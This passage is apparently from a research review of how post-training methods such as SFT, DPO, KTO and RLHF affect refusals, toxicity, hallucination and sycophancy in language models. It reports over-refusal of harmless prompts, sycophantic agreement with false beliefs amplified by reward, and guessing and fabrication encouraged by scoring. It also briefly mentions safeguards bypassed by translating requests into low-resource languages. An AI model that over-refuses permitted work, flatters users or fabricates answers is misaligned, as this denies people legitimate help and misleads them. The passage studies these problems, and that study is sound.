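StrongREJECT contains harmful requests, some stated directly and others disguised in several ways. Plain SFT did worst overall because it left many unsafe answers and made all three models refuse far more harmless prompts. ORPO, a preference-tuning method, beat it on every measure in every model. This is the best evidence here that learning from rejected answers improves refusals.

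Nguyen and colleagues trained the SFT and ORPO models on different data, although they describe the objective as the only change. The SFT models trained on 16,000 harmless prompts and 4,000 from BeaverTails, a dataset of safety judgements. To get pairs for ORPO, the researchers matched those 4,000 prompts against the original BeaverTails data, which produced 11,179 pairs, so ORPO had far more safety examples. Its lower over-refusal is more surprising, because extra safety data would normally make that problem worse, and may well reflect the rejected answers.

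Changing the SFT data can have a similarly large effect. In Gemma, adding reasoning to the answers cut over-refusal from 36.0% to 0.8% and reduced unsafe answers. Gemma and Qwen models trained by SFT with reasoning both refused fewer harmless prompts than their ORPO versions, but handled disguised harmful requests less well. Comparing ORPO only with plain SFT would therefore overstate the training objective's contribution.

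### Does helpfulness training undo safety training?

If SFT teaches refusal, later training for helpfulness might remove it. Several groups have found that fine-tuning can weaken refusals in chat models, even when the new data are harmless. In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, Plaut (2026) expected the same in models that carry out tasks with software tools, but found that most of the safety training survived.

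Plaut used ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks in which one language model acts as the agent and another simulates the results of its actions. Most of the requests are legitimate but risky. In one, a user asks the agent to increase a patient's dose of metformin without saying by how much. Qwen 2.5 7B guessed the new dose and entered it in the record. A judge model scored this 1 out of 3 for safety and 3 out of 3 for helpfulness. After safety training, the same model asked the user to confirm the amount, which the judge scored 3 for safety and 2 for helpfulness.

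The four models in the study had all been through their developers' safety training, but at the start they scored poorly and tended to act at the first opportunity. Learning to refuse harmful chat requests had evidently not taught them to be careful with tools. Refusal would also often be the wrong response, as in the task that asks the agent to send firefighters to a burning building.

To build preference pairs, Plaut ran 27 models on the tasks and paired attempts whose scores for safety or helpfulness differed by at least two points. He then trained the four models with DPO on safety, on helpfulness, or on one after the other. Each model faced new tasks in the test, and a different judge from the one that had scored its training data. He measured how much of the safety training survived as

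persistence = (S₁₂ − S₂) / (S₁ − S₂)

where S₁ is the safety score after safety training alone, S₂ the score after helpfulness training alone, and S₁₂ the score after safety training followed by helpfulness training. With invented scores of 2.5, 1.3 and 2.3, persistence would be 1.0 / 1.2, or 83%. A value of zero would mean that helpfulness training had completely undone the safety training.

The average was 84% at both strengths of the KL penalty that Plaut tried, and individual models ranged from 64% to 105%. (Values above 100% may be noise.) When helpfulness training came first instead, only 11% of its effect survived safety training at one strength of the penalty and 4% at the other.

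The penalty for moving away from the reference model cannot easily explain this persistence. It kept each model near its safety-trained version during helpfulness training, but an equal penalty had applied during safety training, which still changed the models much more. Plaut suggests that careful behaviour may already be close to a good solution for helpfulness, so later training changes it little. He also concedes that the helpfulness training might simply have been ineffective, in which case persistence would be high whatever the first round had taught.

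He presents the result as a new kind of test and says it does not contradict the earlier work. This is fair, since the earlier studies mostly measured compliance with harmful requests. Both of his training rounds also used DPO, so they don't show whether refusals learned through SFT would last as well. Olmo 3 Instruct is a rough comparison. On AILuminate, its DPO and RL stages reversed about a sixth of SFT's reduction in unsafe answers, although neither stage trained purely for helpfulness.

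Order can matter within safety training too. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) describes models trained both to refuse harmful requests and to decline questions beyond their knowledge. The models lost a good deal of general ability when they learned to refuse harmful requests first, but kept it when the order was reversed.

### How refusal changes inside the model

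Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, looked for refusal in the activations, the lists of numbers that a network computes as it reads a prompt. They averaged the activations for harmful prompts and for harmless ones, and took the difference:

refusal direction = mean activation(harmful) − mean activation(harmless)

They found a truthfulness direction in the same way, from true and false statements. They compared two models using the cosine similarity between the models' directions, which is 1 when the directions are identical and 0 when they are at right angles.

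The truthfulness direction was very similar before and after post-training, while the refusal direction changed. A tuned model's refusal direction also worked in the base model, but the base model's refusal direction had limited effect in the tuned model. This fits the idea that post-training builds something new for refusal, whereas much of what the model uses to judge truth is already in the base model.

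Du and colleagues included SFT models and found that the refusal direction in Llama-3.1-8B differed between the base, SFT and fully post-trained versions. However, the SFT version came from the Tülu project and the fully post-trained one from Meta, so the difference between those two may reflect the change of developer and data as well as the later training stages. The harmful and harmless prompts also came from separate datasets, so in a base model that rarely refuses, the "refusal" direction might partly reflect differences in the prompts' subject or wording.

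A new refusal direction is compatible with An and colleagues' finding that base models can already tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Recognising harm differs from deciding to refuse, and fine-tuning may mainly connect the two. Nguyen and colleagues found some support for this in nearly all their models, where the earliest layers already influenced refusal. They interpret this influence as knowledge of harmful concepts from pretraining.

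They also found that each of their three kinds of training produced a different refusal direction, and that all three differed from the base model's. In all three model families, the directions from plain SFT and ORPO were more similar to each other than either was to the direction from SFT with reasoning. In Llama and Qwen, the refusal signal under plain SFT and ORPO was strongest around the later middle layers and then declined, while under SFT with reasoning it grew gradually through the network.

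Nguyen and colleagues conclude that refusal depends on the training method as well as the data. But plain SFT and SFT with reasoning use the same loss, and differ in whether the example answers contain reasoning. The largest internal difference they found therefore came from changing the answers the model imitated, and adding a preference objective had a smaller internal effect.

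## Which stage reduces toxic language?

SFT, preference tuning and changes to pretraining have all made models less toxic when the training data dealt with toxic language. The preference objective alone doesn't reduce toxicity. InstructGPT, which was trained on general judgements of helpfulness, was no less toxic than GPT-3 unless it was prompted to be respectful. DPO reduces toxicity well when trained on pairs that contrast toxic with harmless text, but most studies showing this don't compare it with an SFT model.

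### How researchers score toxicity

Toxicity here means offensive wording in the model's own text, such as insults, slurs and obscenities. It differs from helping with harmful requests, since a model can politely explain how to make a bomb, or swear at a user while refusing to. The usual test, RealToxicityPrompts, gives the model sentence openings to continue rather than requests. Many researchers score the continuations with Perspective API, an automated classifier that estimates the probability that a text is toxic.

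A model's result also depends on how researchers combine the scores. Li, Yong and Bach (2024), in *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, sample 25 continuations for each prompt, with scores s₁ to s₂₅, and report three measures:

- expected maximum toxicity = the average over prompts of max(s₁, …, s₂₅)
- toxicity probability = the share of prompts for which max(s₁, …, s₂₅) is at least 0.5
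- average toxicity = the average of all the scores

Suppose 24 continuations of a prompt score 0.05 and one scores 0.60. The maximum is 0.60, so the prompt counts as having produced toxic text, although the average is only 0.072. The first two measures suit a developer who worries about rare bad outputs, but they make a model look much more toxic than its typical continuation.

### What the toxic examples add

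Preference pairs suit this problem because toxic text is easy to produce on purpose and a fluent alternative is usually available. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, built 24,576 pairs from Wikipedia sentences. They generated the chosen continuation by having GPT-2 pick the most likely token at every step, and the rejected one by using a toxicity classifier to steer GPT-2 towards offensive words.

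SFT on the chosen continuations would have taught GPT-2 little about toxicity, because they were already what it was most likely to write. Nearly all the new information in each pair is in the rejected text, so Lee and colleagues' data give a contrastive method an advantage over SFT. Negative examples matter less when the good answers differ a lot from the model's usual output, as when a written refusal replaces an insult.

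### How DPO made GPT-2 less toxic

Lee and colleagues wanted to know what DPO changes inside a model. They used GPT-2 Medium, a small base model with 24 layers. Each layer has a block of 4,096 neurons, which reads a list of numbers x and adds this to it:

Σᵢ mᵢ vᵢ, where mᵢ = g(x · kᵢ)

The key vector kᵢ determines which inputs activate neuron i. The fixed function g keeps large positive inputs and shrinks negative ones to almost zero. The neuron adds its value vector vᵢ, scaled by its activation mᵢ, which makes some tokens more likely and others less likely.

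To find the neurons that promote toxic words, Lee and colleagues trained a linear probe on about 560,000 online comments labelled toxic or non-toxic. The probe classified 94% of held-out comments correctly. They then picked the 128 value vectors whose directions were closest to the probe's. These vectors mostly promoted swear words, insults and sexual terms. Subtracting one of them from the last layer's output cut the toxicity score on 1,199 especially provocative prompts from 0.453 to 0.305.

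DPO cut the toxicity score to 0.208. The model became slightly worse at predicting ordinary text, with perplexity (a measure of prediction error) rising from 21.7 to 23.3. But DPO barely changed the weights. Every set of parameters had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original version, and the toxic value vectors were essentially unchanged.

However, the toxic neurons had become less active. Lee and colleagues traced this to many tiny changes in earlier layers, which together shifted x away from the inputs that activate those neurons. They describe the model as bypassing its toxic components.

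They then reversed the effect by making seven of the toxic neurons' key vectors ten times as large, so that the neurons responded more strongly. Toxicity rose to 0.458, about where it had started, and perplexity stayed the same. This is good evidence that the model could still write toxic text after DPO, but weaker evidence that DPO worked by bypassing these neurons, since enlarging their keys might make any version of GPT-2 more toxic.

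### A change spread across the whole network

In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) tested the bypass explanation. They trained GPT-2 Medium and three larger base models with DPO on Lee and colleagues' pairs, and recorded the neurons' average activations. Then, in each original model, they set only the 256 most toxic neurons to their average activations after DPO. If DPO works by quietening these neurons, this should lower toxicity about as much as DPO does.

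| Model | Before DPO | After DPO | Original model with 256 toxic neurons reset | Original model with four neuron groups reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 0.139 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 0.278 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 0.260 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 0.138 |

The toxic neurons account for 24% of DPO's effect in GPT-2 and as little as 2.5% in Gemma. Lee and colleagues had found a real part of the mechanism in the model where it matters most, but it is a small part elsewhere. (The untuned GPT-2 Medium scores 0.545 here and 0.453 in the earlier study, on the same 1,199 prompts. Yang and colleagues used a different classifier, Detoxify, so scores from different studies aren't comparable.)

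The rest of the effect was spread over about half of the neurons. Among these, activations fell in neurons whose value vectors point in the toxic direction and rose in those whose value vectors point away from it. Yang and colleagues split both kinds by whether the activation was positive or negative before DPO, which gives the four groups in the last column. Resetting all four groups matched or nearly matched DPO in two models and beat it in the other two. It could beat DPO because the researchers included only neurons whose changes reduced toxicity, while DPO also changed others in ways that increased it.

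A better test of the explanation used no information from DPO. Yang and colleagues adjusted the activations of 55% of the neurons by 1%, weakening the push towards toxic words and strengthening the push away from them. This reduced toxicity to DPO's level or below in all four models without changing any weights. However, the edited models' continuations of Wikipedia sentences overlapped less with the real text.

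Both studies found that DPO left a model's toxic abilities largely in place. Lee and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty spreads small changes across the model. Ordinary SFT has no such penalty and might make larger, more local changes. But neither study trained an SFT model on the same text, so they can't show that only preference tuning masks abilities instead of removing them.

### From English to 17 languages

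Li and colleagues trained six multilingual models with DPO on the same 24,576 English pairs. They tested the models on about 1,000 prompts in each of 17 languages, including Chinese, Arabic, Russian, Spanish and Indonesian. Some prompts were professional translations of RealToxicityPrompts, and others targeted offensive language specific to a culture. The table gives averages over all 17 languages.

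| Model | Toxicity probability before | Toxicity probability after | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mGPT 1.3B | 46.8% | 3.9% | 18.7 | 23.7 |
| BLOOM 1.7B | 45.6% | 6.3% | 18.6 | 25.4 |
| BLOOM 7.1B | 49.2% | 14.5% | 19.1 | 21.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 55.5% | 21.4% | 14.3 | 17.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 64.2% | 20.1% | 16.3 | 19.9 |
| Aya-23 8B | 56.8% | 23.2% | 15.8 | 18.3 |

These percentages are the share of prompts for which at least one of 25 continuations was toxic. If every continuation had the same independent chance of being toxic, mGPT's drop from 46.8% to 3.9% would mean that the share of toxic continuations fell from about 2.5% to 0.16%, which is still a very large proportional improvement. Li and colleagues attribute the smaller drops in the larger models to training less than 2% of their parameters, whereas they trained all the parameters of mGPT and the smaller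 BLOOM model.

Training on English data could reduce toxicity in other languages because the model uses some of the same neurons across languages. In mGPT, Li and colleagues found 36 active neurons whose value vectors promoted toxic words. Some of these neurons promoted words with similar meanings in several languages. Turning the 36 neurons down by hand reduced average toxicity across the 17 languages from 0.175 to 0.032. Their activations also fell in every language after DPO.

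Strongly suppressing the 36 neurons by hand shows that they can control toxicity, but Yang and colleagues' results suggest that the changes DPO itself made to their activations might explain only a fraction of its effect. There is better evidence that transfer depends on how similarly a model represents English and the other language. Li and colleagues measured this similarity by using mGPT's internal representations to match sentences to their English translations. Matching accuracy correlated with the reduction in toxicity (r = 0.73). Toxicity fell least in Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech, which also had the least text in mGPT's pretraining data.

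Refusal training does not transfer as well to other languages. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026), a review of 50 studies, reports that translating harmful English requests into languages with little training text got past GPT-4's safeguards 79% of the time, compared with under 15% for widely used languages. Part of the contrast with Li and colleagues' results comes from the choice of languages. They could not test the least-resourced languages because Perspective API supports none of them.

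The study compares each model before and after DPO but does not test an SFT version. SFT on harmless English text might also have transferred, though the design of the preference pairs makes that doubtful.

### SFT, DPO and KTO in Singlish

In *Safe at the Margins*, Lim, Khoo and colleagues (2025) compared SFT with preference tuning on Singlish, an English creole spoken in Singapore. They started from SEA-Lion, an 8-billion-parameter model that had already learned to follow instructions, and put real posts from Singaporean forums into prompts such as a request to continue a conversation. For prompts built on toxic posts, they used refusals written by GPT-4o as the good answers and SEA-Lion's own toxic replies as the bad ones. For prompts built on harmless posts, the good answer was SEA-Lion's ordinary reply, and there was no bad one.

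Besides SFT and DPO, the study tested Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO), which learns from single answers labelled good or bad. With r = log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) and z standing for the KL divergence from the reference model, its loss is

1 − σ(β(r − z)) for a good answer, and 1 − σ(β(z − r)) for a bad one

KTO could therefore use the harmless prompts, while DPO, which needs pairs, could not.

| Training | Toxic replies to unsafe prompts | Unsafe prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused | Toxic replies, ToxiGen |
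|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SEA-Lion) | 50.5% | 9.3% | 0.2% | 19.5% |
| SFT | 9.8% | 98.5% | 1.2% | 9.8% |
| KTO | 5.5% | 76.5% | 3.4% | 9.4% |
| DPO | 7.4% | 92.7% | 69.4% | 6.1% |
| SFT, then KTO | 8.7% | 99.6% | 1.0% | 5.9% |
| SFT, then DPO | 8.1% | 99.4% | 24.0% | 5.5% |
| SFT, then KTO on unsafe prompts only | 8.4% | 99.3% | 30.6% | 4.5% |

(ToxiGen contains machine-written statements about minority groups.)

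Lim and colleagues found that KTO alone and DPO alone each produced fewer toxic replies than SFT alone, so their conclusion that SFT alone significantly outperforms both holds for refusals but not for toxicity. However, the DPO model also refused 69.4% of harmless prompts. Every preferred answer in its training data was a refusal, so the model could easily lower its loss by refusing everything.

The last two rows compare DPO and KTO on equal data. When KTO also had only unsafe prompts, it refused even more harmless prompts than DPO did. KTO's advantage therefore came from the harmless examples it could use, not from a better formula for telling harmless prompts from toxic ones. SFT had those examples too, so comparing it with DPO mostly compares two datasets. Comparing SFT with KTO is fairer, but KTO also saw the toxic replies, and SFT had a learning rate 40 times as high.

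The toxicity scores also need careful interpretation. The SFT model refused 98.5% of unsafe prompts, yet the classifier labelled 9.8% of its replies toxic. Since at most 1.5% of the replies were not refusals, at least 8.3% must have been counted as both refusals and toxic. Perhaps the refusals repeated offensive words from the prompt, or the classifier mislabelled them. The KTO model may have scored better partly because it refused less often.

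On Singlish, adding KTO after SFT lowered the toxicity rate by 1.1 points, less than the 1.6-point spread between SFT runs that differed only in the number of weights trained. SFT therefore produced nearly all of the reduction when it came first, though KTO alone could have produced as large a reduction. On ToxiGen, adding either preference method after SFT lowered the rate from 9.8% to below 6%. This reduction is larger, but ToxiGen had only 740 test statements, so it means at most 32 fewer toxic replies.

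The table shows that the toxicity rate fell from 50.5% to 8.7% in the recommended model, a reduction of 83%. The abstract gives the reduction as 99%, and Lemofouet and colleagues repeat that figure, but it fits the refusal results instead.

As a side effect of SFT, SEA-Lion's normalised score on IFEval, which tests how well a model follows precise instructions, fell from 78.7 to 71.9, but it rose to 79.9 after KTO.

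### Toxic text in pretraining

A base model learns toxic language from its pretraining text, so a developer could also reduce toxicity at that stage, most simply by removing offensive documents. *Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration* (2021) used a language model to pick out documents that made certain offensive phrases more likely. Models trained on the remaining text had lower maximum toxicity than models trained on unfiltered text or on text filtered with a list of banned words. Filtering for a single theme, such as racism, also lowered overall toxicity.

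In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023), Korbak and colleagues compared filtering out offensive text with ways of keeping it. They scored pretraining text with a reward function and tried several training objectives that used the scores. In conditional training, the model learns to predict each passage given its score, so a developer can later ask for the kind of text that scores well. The model still learns from toxic passages, but as examples of text that scores badly.

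Conditional training labels text as good or bad and trains on it with the same next-token prediction as SFT. The model can therefore learn from the contrast between good and bad text without DPO or a reward model to score its answers.

Korbak and colleagues also pretrained models normally, then fine-tuned them with conditional training on 330 million or 1.6 billion tokens. This changes the training stage while keeping the objective the same, which none of the DPO studies do. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), which includes the work as a chapter, concludes that developers should use preferences from the start of training, not only during fine-tuning. However, the fine-tuned models were trained on less scored text, which may explain some of the advantage of starting early.

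The same work recommends keeping text that violates people's preferences in the training data. A model trained this way retains the ability to write toxic text, as Lee and colleagues' model did after DPO. Only filtering is meant to prevent a model from learning to write such text.

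## Does preference tuning make a model more honest?

Preference tuning can make a model more or less honest, depending on how developers choose the preferred answers. In the InstructGPT experiments, PPO greatly raised the share of true and informative answers on TruthfulQA, but the finished model invented content about twice as often as the SFT model in tasks based on a source text. Honesty involves several behaviours, and tuning can improve one while worsening another. A model can invent facts, fail to admit that it doesn't know something, or abandon a correct answer when the user objects. The last of these is a form of sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering the user at the cost of accuracy.

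### Training on facts the model does not know

Suppose an annotator answers the question "Where is Benedict located?" with "Hubbard County". SFT raises the probability of that answer even if the base model never learned the fact. The model may memorise the answer, but it may also learn to name a place whenever a question asks for one, whether or not it knows the answer. The annotator can't easily prevent this because they can't see what the model knows. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Yoav Goldberg, among others, made versions of this argument between 2021 and 2023.

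Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested it in a controlled experiment. They used PaLM 2-S, a base model from Google, and questions built from Wikidata, a public database of facts. To test what the model knew, they asked it each question with ten different sets of worked examples, and each time recorded its most likely answer and 16 randomly sampled ones. They counted a fact as unknown if all 170 answers were wrong, which happened for 36% of the questions. They then fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, tested it on other questions, and used its wrong answers to measure invention.

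The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. At its best point, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, it had learned most of the known examples and few of the unknown ones. Removing the unknown examples from the dataset made almost no difference at that stage. After 50 passes the model had learned everything, and the unknown examples did clear harm. Gekhman and colleagues summarised the pattern with a fitted equation:

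accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3 · (known examples learned / all examples) − 8.3 · (unknown examples learned / all examples)

For a dataset split evenly between known and unknown facts, the equation gives about 41% for a model that has learned only the known half and about 36% for one that has learned both halves.

The model also became worse at recalling facts it had known well. After 50 passes through unknown facts alone, it correctly answered 55.8% of the questions that the base model had reliably got right, compared with 95.6% when training stopped early. Accuracy also fell on kinds of question that were absent from the training data. Gekhman and colleagues infer that the model learned to give answers that weren't based on what it knew. Ordinary forgetting is another possible explanation, since memorising unfamiliar facts may require larger changes to the weights. Long training alone can't be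 the cause, because 50 passes through well-known facts did almost no harm.

The researchers also tried replacing the answers to unknown training questions with "I don't know". Half of the facts in this dataset were unknown. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

| Answers to unknown training questions | Length of training | Test questions attempted | Attempts that were correct | Wrong answers, as a share of all questions |
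|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | Stopped early | 100% | 43.0% | 57.0% |
| Correct answers | 50 passes | 100% | 38.8% | 61.2% |
| "I don't know" | Stopped early | 58.7% | 61.8% | 22.4% |
| "I don't know" | 50 passes | 55.6% | 61.8% | 21.2% |

The new labels cut wrong answers by more than half, but with early stopping the model also answered fewer questions correctly, 36% of the total instead of 43%. SFT can therefore teach a model to admit ignorance without any reward, but the labels must fit what that particular model knows. Finding them took more than 15 million trial answers, and the same labels would teach a model with different knowledge to say it doesn't know things it does know.

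Kang and colleagues (2024) found that fine-tuned models answer unfamiliar questions the way the unfamiliar examples in their training data were answered, which helps explain why changing a label has such a large effect. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reports that learning a new fact makes the words of its answer more likely even in unrelated contexts. Because of this problem, Llama 3's developers kept their instruction data in line with what the model had learned in pretraining.

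### Rewards for guessing and for abstaining

RL looks better suited to teaching abstention, because the model's own successes and failures show what it knows. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t / (1 − t) points. If the model has a probability p of being right, its expected reward for answering is

p − (1 − p) · t / (1 − t)

The expected score for answering is positive only when p is greater than t. At t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points, so a model that is right 60% of the time on some type of question would average −0.6 by answering and would do better to abstain. If there is no penalty for wrong answers, guessing is better than abstaining even with a 1% chance of being right.

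In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) propose this scoring rule for benchmarks, with the threshold t stated in the prompt. (They give the penalty at t = 0.75 as 2 points, but their formula makes it 3.) They argue that existing benchmarks reward guessing, so developers who optimise models for those benchmarks encourage it. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed give no credit for "I don't know", and the other gives partial credit. As an illustration, they asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates.

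The point about incentives is hard to dispute, but Kalai and colleagues did not train a model under the old and new scoring rules and compare the results, so their work doesn't show how much invention these incentives cause. Their argument also isn't specific to preference tuning. A developer who selects SFT data by benchmark score would favour guessing too, and an RL reward with a suitable penalty would discourage it.

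Some invention starts in pretraining anyway. Kalai and colleagues compare writing true statements with the easier task of telling true statements from false ones. Let V be the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible errors. They prove that

error rate of the base model ≥ 2 · (misclassification rate) − |V| / |E| − δ

The misclassification rate is how often the base model's probabilities fail to separate valid statements from errors in an even mixture of the two. The term δ is a calibration error that they expect to be small after pretraining. For birthdays, |V| / |E| is tiny because each person has one correct date and 364 wrong ones. No pattern in the dates helps a model tell the correct date from the wrong ones. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, they expect the base model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the training text contains no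 errors. Post-training then has to deal with false statements that the base model already tends to produce, and they credit RLHF and DPO with reducing some of these, such as common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

When preference tuning uses human judgements, the reward depends on what annotators like. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that annotators often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, so a plausible fabrication can receive a higher reward than an admission of ignorance. This is likely where annotators don't check facts, but it is a claim about incentives. Measuring the effect on the model requires counting its true and false statements after each stage of training.

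### Counting facts after SFT and DPO

In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) made such counts for Llama 2. They trained the 7-billion-parameter base model only to write biographies, with 500 people as training subjects and 183 others as test subjects. An automatic tool split each biography into separate claims and checked them. In some versions, the same model wrote the training biographies with access to retrieved documents, which made its writing considerably more accurate.

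| Llama 2 7B | Claims that were correct | Correct claims per biography | False claims per biography |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model with example biographies in the prompt | 39.1% | 14.4 | 22.0 |
| Base model with retrieved documents as well | 55.4% | 18.6 | 15.9 |
| SFT on the model's own biographies | 37.9% | 13.4 | 21.8 |
| SFT on biographies written with retrieval | 35.7% | 13.5 | 23.7 |
| DPO, own biographies ranked by accuracy | 41.6% | 15.4 | 20.7 |
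| DPO, biographies written with retrieval preferred to own | 23.5% | 12.7 | 34.9 |

More accurate training text produced a less accurate model under both SFT and DPO. This fits the argument about unknown facts, because the retrieved documents contained details the model had not learned. The problem was much worse under DPO. Its pairs contrasted writing based on documents with writing from memory, so the model may have learned to supply the kind of detail a writer with documents would have. When the pairs ranked the model's own biographies by accuracy, the same DPO loss gave the best result of any fine-tuned version. The gap between the two DPO models is 18 percentage points, compared with about 2 points between the two SFT models.

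Lin and colleagues then trained the 70-billion-parameter model on varied requests. Standard SFT used 3,200 requests with human answers. For standard DPO, the SFT model judged which of its answers followed instructions better. Another version of DPO ranked answers to factual requests by the share of their claims that retrieved documents supported. The full FLAME method combined both kinds of preference pair, and its SFT stage replaced human answers to factual requests with answers from the base model.

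| Llama 2 70B | Correct claims, biographies | Correct / false claims per biography | Correct claims, 241 general factual requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model with example biographies in the prompt | 53.1% | 15.3 / 13.5 | – |
| Standard SFT | 44.7% | 21.1 / 26.8 | 38.6% |
| Standard SFT, then DPO for helpfulness | 42.3% | 24.6 / 35.0 | 41.6% |
| Standard SFT, then DPO for accuracy | 47.1% | 19.8 / 23.9 | 48.2% |
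| FLAME in both stages | 47.9% | 25.9 / 28.5 | 48.7% |

On biographies, SFT lowered accuracy by more than DPO for helpfulness did. DPO made the biographies about 22% longer and added 3.5 correct claims and 8.2 false ones to each. Length is probably a large part of why accuracy fell after DPO, because a model that keeps writing about an obscure person soon runs out of facts it has learned. But on the general factual requests, DPO for helpfulness raised the share of correct claims, even though these answers also became longer.

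DPO for accuracy reduced false claims in both tests but made answers less helpful. A GPT-4 judge preferred them to the standard DPO model's answers only 40.8% of the time. The full FLAME method avoided this loss of helpfulness, with a win rate of 51.2%. On little-known people, models trained for accuracy gave shorter accounts, a mild way of admitting ignorance. Because the training reward and the test both measure the share of supported claims, some of the improvement may be specific to this kind of automatic check.

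### Admitting that the evidence is missing

A question about a picture makes ignorance easier to study, since researchers can choose questions that the picture can't answer. Suresh, Dayal and colleagues (2026), in *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient*, did this with three models that accept images and text. The test had 900 questions about 176 images. Some rested on a false premise or a vague description, while others asked for missing context or a subjective judgement. The researchers compared versions of each model trained with SFT, DPO, ORPO (which adds a preference term to the SFT loss) and SimPO. The training set had 10,000 examples and shared no images with the test. These are the shares of unanswerable questions that each version declined:

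| Model | Before | SFT | ORPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-2B | 13.9% | 87.7% | 83.9% | 40.4% | 20.0% |
| InternVL3-8B | 26.6% | 90.3% | 87.3% | 31.1% | 27.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 34.7% | 94.9% | 94.2% | 88.7% | 38.9% |

SFT and ORPO raised the refusal rate to between 83.9% and 94.9%, while DPO's results ranged from 31.1% to 88.7%. The loss functions may explain the difference. SFT and ORPO directly raise the probability of the training refusals, while DPO and SimPO only widen the gap between a refusal and the rejected answer, which need not make refusal the most likely response. This doesn't explain why DPO worked so well on Qwen, and Suresh and colleagues don't claim that their comparison isolates the effect of each objective.

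A high refusal rate is also weak evidence that the model noticed the missing evidence. Every question in the main test was unanswerable, so a model could score 100% by declining everything. To check for this, the researchers asked each version to describe the 176 images, and none of them refused. But a request for a description looks very different from the test questions, so SFT may still have taught the models to decline a style of question. Answerable questions of the same form would be a much better check.

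Many of the refusals were also muddled, combining refusal language with an attempt to answer. Such mixed responses made up as much as 30.8% of the smaller InternVL model's responses after SFT and 33.2% after ORPO, and 24.1% of Qwen's after DPO. Before this training, they made up at most 5.3% of any model's responses.

Even without the new training, instructing the models to refuse when the image lacked sufficient evidence raised their refusal rates to between 41% and 65%. The models therefore had much of this ability beforehand, though their developers had already post-trained all three.

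### Human preferences for agreement

The usual explanation of sycophancy is that people prefer answers that agree with them, and RLHF trains the model to give such answers. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for this preference in Anthropic's helpfulness data. They described each pair of answers by 23 features and used a statistical model to estimate how each feature affected the annotator's choice. Other things being equal, annotators somewhat favoured answers that matched the user's beliefs, but they also favoured truthful answers. This result does not show how much the preference for agreement affects a trained model. All the assistants in which they observed sycophancy had been trained on human feedback, so they had no comparison with assistants trained without it.

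Later work suggests that preference data rewards flattery less, and in fewer cases, than earlier work implied. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three preference datasets, including Anthropic's, with a grader that took into account whether the user's claim was valid. Preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred where agreeing with the user was appropriate. An annotator who prefers agreement with a correct user is rewarding accuracy, which researchers can mistake for a taste for flattery if they ignore whether the user was right.

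Even a small preference can grow during training. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when this happens, starting from the exact solution of the RLHF objective. Take a prompt in which the user states a false belief. Let p be the probability that the starting model endorses it, and let M₁ and M₀ be the averages of exp(r / β) over endorsing and correcting answers, where r is the reward and β the weight of the KL penalty. Then

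change in the probability of endorsing = p(1 − p)(M₁ − M₀) / Z, where Z = pM₁ + (1 − p)M₀

Suppose p is 0.3, every endorsing answer gets a reward of 1 and every correcting answer gets 0. At β = 1, M₁ is 2.72, M₀ is 1 and Z is 1.52, so the probability of endorsing the false belief rises from 30% to 54%. At β = 0.5, it rises to 76%. If the starting model endorsed the belief only 1% of the time, the same reward at β = 1 would raise this to just 2.7%. Pretraining and SFT are therefore important under this formula, because a model that already corrects the user consistently has little sycophancy for the reward to amplify.

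A reward that favours correction on average can still increase sycophancy, so a developer can't rule this out by comparing average rewards. Suppose that all correcting answers score 1, while 90% of endorsing answers score 0 and the other 10% are charming enough to score 4. The endorsing answers average only 0.4. With a strong penalty, β = 10, M₁ (endorsing) is 1.05 and M₀ (correcting) is 1.11, so endorsement becomes less common. With a weaker penalty, β = 1, M₁ is 6.36 and M₀ is 2.72, so endorsement becomes more common, because the rare high scores account for most of M₁.

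Shapira and colleagues trace reward differences that favour agreement to annotators who favour it, and propose subtracting a penalty for agreement from the reward. In their computational experiments, these differences were common and changed the model's behaviour in every configuration they considered. Their analysis assumes that training reaches the exact optimum, which real training only approximates. It also takes the reward as given, so it would apply equally to a reward that favoured agreement for some other reason.

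### How Olmo 3 became more sycophantic

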